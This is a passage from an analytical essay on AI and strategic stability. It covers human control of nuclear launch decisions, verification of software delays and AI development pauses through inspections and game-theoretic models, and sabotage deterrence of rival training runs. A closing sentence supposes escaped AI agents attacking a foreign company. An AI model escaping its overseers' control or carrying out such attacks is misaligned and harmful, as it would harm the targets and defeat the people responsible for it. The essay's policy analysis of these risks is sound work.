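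Rules on human control are strictest for nuclear weapons. As Horowitz recounts, the United States promised in 2022 to keep a "human in the loop" for decisions to use them, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control them. Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, quotes a 2012 Pentagon directive that defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive did not ban them but required appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The January memo contains no rule on human control and orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it.

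Even where the rules require a person's approval, automation bias can make that approval useless as a check. Horowitz expects people to trust a new military technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and to judge it accurately only with experience. He recommends training operators in what algorithms can and cannot do.

Horowitz also expects governments that are confident in their ability to retaliate to take fewer risks with AI, as the rule for waiting predicts. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, which may feel more vulnerable, could find automation more tempting. He acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to test these claims. The tests of AI models by Cobben and colleagues do not provide that evidence, because no model had to judge whether a warning was real.

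### How automation could reduce the danger

In GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk, Horowitz distinguishes two features of autonomous weapons, greater speed and less human control. The two don't have to go together, since an automated system could detect a launch in one second instead of five minutes and give a person the time saved to think more carefully. Horowitz adds that tired, angry or poorly trained people make deadly mistakes too, and that armies have good reason to avoid weapons they can't control.

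A fast system can also check for an attack more often. Suppose the chance that an attack begins on a given day is 0.1 per cent, and a sensor with the accuracy assumed earlier checks every minute. It would raise about 14 false alarms a day, and a single alarm would have only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being real. But after four alarms in a row, which would take only a few minutes, the chance of an attack would be 98 per cent. That figure holds only if the errors are independent, and a reflection that triggers a false alarm at noon will probably still trigger one at 12.01. A different kind of sensor would add more information than repeated checks by the same one.

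Another defence of automation is that its danger can serve as a threat. Schelling pointed out that a state can make a rival back down by creating a small risk of war that neither side fully controls, such as 1 per cent a week until the rival complies. The risk must be small because war might start before the rival has had time to respond, and even 1 per cent a week adds up to almost 10 per cent after ten weeks. An executor that responds to the first alarm creates such a risk even if its owner never intended a threat. In the earlier example, it also raises from 9 to 51 per cent the chance that the rival's own alarm is real, so the rival might strike instead of backing down.

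A state can also make its rival less fearful. Schelling compared two hostile states to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can't do business without both locks. Similarly, a rich state might gain by paying for its rival's warning system or by visibly giving up some of its own ability to launch a surprise attack.

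## Could two states verify an agreement to stay slow, and for how long would it hold?

A state that gives up the ability to attack quickly reassures its rival only if the rival can verify the change. A promise not to train a more powerful AI system is relatively easy to check, because training takes buildings full of chips, with power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A promise that an AI executor will wait ten minutes before responding to an alarm is much harder to check, because the delay is one setting in a program. An officer can change it in seconds, and nothing will look different from outside the building.

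### What inspectors can see

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* examines 24 military technologies and finds that two properties affect the chances of an agreement. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. The other is how widely states use the technology, because inspectors checking a widely used technology will also see many things unrelated to the agreement.

| | Narrow use | Use throughout the economy and armed forces |
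|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognize | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Aircraft and warships: states restrict inspections, but need fewer of them |
| Military use is hard to recognize | Nuclear technology: needs intensive inspections, which states can tolerate | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". A delay in an AI executor probably belongs there, since the software may look the same with or without the delay and may share computers with many other programs. Training a large AI model is easier to monitor because, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, it needs thousands of connected chips and a lot of power. But the same chips may also serve commercial products and intelligence work, so an inspector checking how they were used may learn about those too.

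### Proving that a person decided

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts that wants limits on military robots, considered the problem of software early on. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon had no autonomous option, because adding one might only mean flipping a software switch. They proposed checking afterwards that a person had ordered each attack:

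1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and commander each identify themselves with a physical key.
2. A device called a "glass box", whose design is open to everybody, turns this record into a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. It stores the hash with the time of the command.
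3. A second glass box on the weapon receives the hash and logs the time of firing.
4. International inspectors collect the hashes on routine visits. The state keeps the records and has to produce one only if there is evidence of an illegal attack.

If a state altered a record, the record would no longer match its hash, and if a weapon fired before the command, the recorded times would be in the wrong order. A rival could learn nothing about tactics from the hashes themselves.

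The same system could verify a delay if it also logged when the alarm reached the operator. But it could not show that the operator used the time to think, because an officer who approved every strike after exactly ten minutes would still appear to comply.

Gubrud and Altmann's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* relies on after-the-fact evidence to deter violations, with inspections and national intelligence as a backstop. That is plausible for weapons that a state uses often and in small numbers, but a state that expects to win a war with its first fast strike has little reason to fear an inspector who reads the log later. The other safeguard is that a powerful autonomous weapon needs large tests, which are hard to hide. This may be true of a swarm of armed drones, but an executor that responds to cyberattacks could go through most of its tests in simulation, where nobody outside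 would notice.

More recent proposals apply similar ideas to AI development. Chips could use cryptography to prove how much computing they had done without revealing what they had trained. Daley cites work that reduced the information leaked in six narrow verification tasks, but says this work doesn't show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

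Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their weapons because inspections that check compliance also reveal where a state is weak. They argue that secrecy alone doesn't explain the rarity of agreements, because a state can always let in more inspectors. In their model, if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

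Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement. Suppose a state gains 20 by arming secretly if nobody notices, and loses 30 if its rival finds out. It will comply if inspections have at least a 40 per cent chance of catching it. Suppose the agreement is worth 30 to the inspecting state, while exploiting its rival's weaknesses would be worth 5 without inspections and 5 more for every 10 percentage points of detection. At 50 per cent detection, exploiting them is worth as much as the agreement, so workable inspections must catch between 40 and 50 per cent of cheating. If every 10 points of detection added 7 instead of 5, the upper limit would be 36 per cent, and no level of inspection would satisfy both states.

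Three historical examples fit this account:

- In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed these partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had.
- Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons.
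- In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realized that it couldn't accept the same inspections itself. The treaty of 1987 instead relied on more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor could tell whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases because they differ in period and weapon, so the cases show that the problem is widespread but not how often it was decisive. Coe and Vaynman suggest that better sensors, more open societies and a trusted third party can each make agreement easier. But a third party may leak information, as the UN inspectors in Iraq reportedly did.

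Disclosing a delay in a military response may be especially dangerous. A state that proves its executor waits ten minutes also tells its rival that an attack has ten minutes to succeed. A state can safely prove the delay only if its forces could survive those ten minutes, which is another reason why protecting forces from a first strike matters.

AI can also make inspection more revealing. Daley describes how better analysis lets a rival infer more from harmless-looking data, such as when chips are busy. The inspected state responds by releasing less data, the other side becomes less certain, and its politicians demand more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

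### How long a pause in AI development could last

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* gives the most explicit answer to how long an agreement could hold, though it concerns development speed. In the paper, two countries consider pausing AI development for 36 months while they continue safety research. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses, but leaves out the military risk of being open to inspectors.

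One country leads the other by six months. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to copy as it catches up.

The game has four stages. First, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both countries race. Second, if the follower accepts, each country pays 27*m* for the monitoring. Third, each country chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. Monitoring detects a secret advance at an average rate of *m* times a month. Fourth, if the detection comes in time, the other country decides whether to restart its own programme.

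Before subtracting the cost of monitoring, the payoffs are the same as earlier: 2.5 each if both countries pause, 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds, and 1 each in a race. A country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6, less than it would get by racing, so its threat to restart after discovering a secret advance is credible.

Let *w* be the response window, the number of months in which a discovery still comes in time. The chance that a secret advance goes undiscovered for that long is exp(−*mw*), so it is worth 1 + 2.2 × exp(−*mw*) on average. This is no more than 2.5 if

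*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. But neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains by avoiding a race, which is 1.5. So 27*m* can be at most 1.5, and *m* at most 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if *w* is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

The time available to detect a secret programme shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats. Both countries keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later can progress faster from the same starting point.

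| Month of the pause | Response window | What enough monitoring costs each country | Is that less than the 1.5 gained by avoiding a race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes, barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the countries gain by avoiding a race. The next table shows how changing one assumption shifts that date.

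| Change | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

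Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to keep. The game stops applying at month 31.8 because so little of the pause remains that the leader will restart on schedule before a cheater can catch up, not because the agreement breaks down.

Every month the leader takes to respond shortens the agreement by about four months. That is a serious problem if critics of arms control are right about how governments behave. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and keeps complying with agreements long after opponents have stopped.

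Gan warns that the figures are illustrative and that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The values he gave to surviving and to controlling AI are not based on evidence. The main example also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it during the pause. In his simulation, a follower that cheats for all 36 months overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and reaches the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, a follower has much less to gain by cheating.

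How long the pause can hold also depends on the assumed risk that a race ends in catastrophe, which is 40 per cent in the payoffs but 80 per cent in the simulation. With the simulation's risks, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather be overtaken than resume racing, so its threat to resume isn't credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the pause can then hold only until month 10.4. If the risk from racing is only 28 per cent, the pause can hold for only about three days at the original cost of monitoring, because avoiding the race is worth less.

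Even when the pause can hold, racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects the other to advance in secret after signing does better by advancing too.

### If cheating takes minutes

The same rule can apply to decision speed. Suppose two armies have promised that their executors will wait for a person, and either could win a decisive advantage in ten minutes by secretly removing the delay. With Gan's payoffs, monitoring would have to detect cheating at an average rate of about once every 26 minutes, or about 1,700 times a month. Each country would pay at most 1.5 for this, so monitoring would have to cost about 1/30,000 of what it does in his example.

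Automatic sensors might achieve this, but the ten minutes must also cover the response. If officers need eight minutes to confirm a report of cheating, only two are left for detection, and monitoring must be five times as intensive. The alternative is to let an executor respond to the report on its own, which would bring back the danger of a false alarm starting a war.

Gan's window for AI development starts at 12 months and shrinks as chips accumulate, whereas the window for a software delay is tiny from the first day. More chips would hardly change the second window, but faster missiles or drones could, by reducing the time an attacker needs after removing the delay.

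There are two ways to lengthen the window. One is to make sure that ten minutes of moving fast is not enough to win, for example by hiding missiles on submarines. The window then lasts until the damage becomes irreversible, which may take days. Contractors already have this advantage, because a rival that wins one morning's jobs hasn't won the market. The other way is to build in a physical delay. If an army stores its warheads six hours' drive from its missiles, it can't load them quickly, and satellites may see the trucks. A six-hour window needs one thirty-sixth as much monitoring as a ten-minute one.

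### Sabotage as a punishment

Restarting one's own programme is a mild punishment, since it leaves the cheater in an open race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first with cyberattacks on its training runs and then, if those fail, with strikes on its data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

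In Gan's example, a harsher punishment, with sabotage leaving a cheater a payoff of 0 instead of 1, would lower the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating from 32 to 22 per cent. The critical window would fall to 4.4 months, and the pause could hold until about month 30.

But a state must be willing to carry out the threat. Suppose sabotage would either restore the pause, worth 2.5 to the saboteur, or start a war, worth −10. Sabotage then beats restarting, which is worth 1, only if the chance of war is below 12 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others, but they still consider carefully designed deterrence a possible alternative to racing.

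Sabotage also has to happen before training finishes. After that, the owner can copy the model, and destroying the data centre that trained it achieves little. Daley therefore wants monitoring that works during training. Attacking early avoids this problem but increases the risk of striking a data centre doing permitted work.

Sabotage seems nearly useless for limiting decision speed. A state can remove a delay without a special building that its rival could attack, and an attack on the computers that control the state's weapons would look like the start of the war that the delay was meant to prevent.

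### What states have agreed

Public agreements between the United States and China are so far much weaker than any of these schemes. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons concerns decision speed, but it set up no inspections and did not say how long a person must have to decide. Each country may well honor the statement anyway, since each has its own reasons to fear a launch by mistake, but for the reasons above, it would be very hard for either to prove that it had done so.

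In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. American officials called the talks a dialogue on superintelligence, while China's statement called them an AI dialogue. Daley had argued a month earlier that early warning was a more modest aim than limiting AI capabilities, but that both countries might accept it if neither expected a small lead to last.

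Many more states take part in talks on autonomous weapons, which the UN has hosted in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. Their mandate was to draft the elements of an agreement in time for a review conference in 2026. The details would also be difficult to verify. Gubrud and Altmann propose allowing automatic interceptors that protect people from incoming missiles, but requiring them to wait for a human decision for as long as safety allowed. Inspectors would then have to judge how many seconds that was.

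An incident channel could be useful sooner. If escaped AI agents attacked a foreign company, the government of the country they came from could use the channel to tell the other government that it had not ordered the attack. But the message can prevent retaliation only if the other side's executors wait long enough for someone to receive it.
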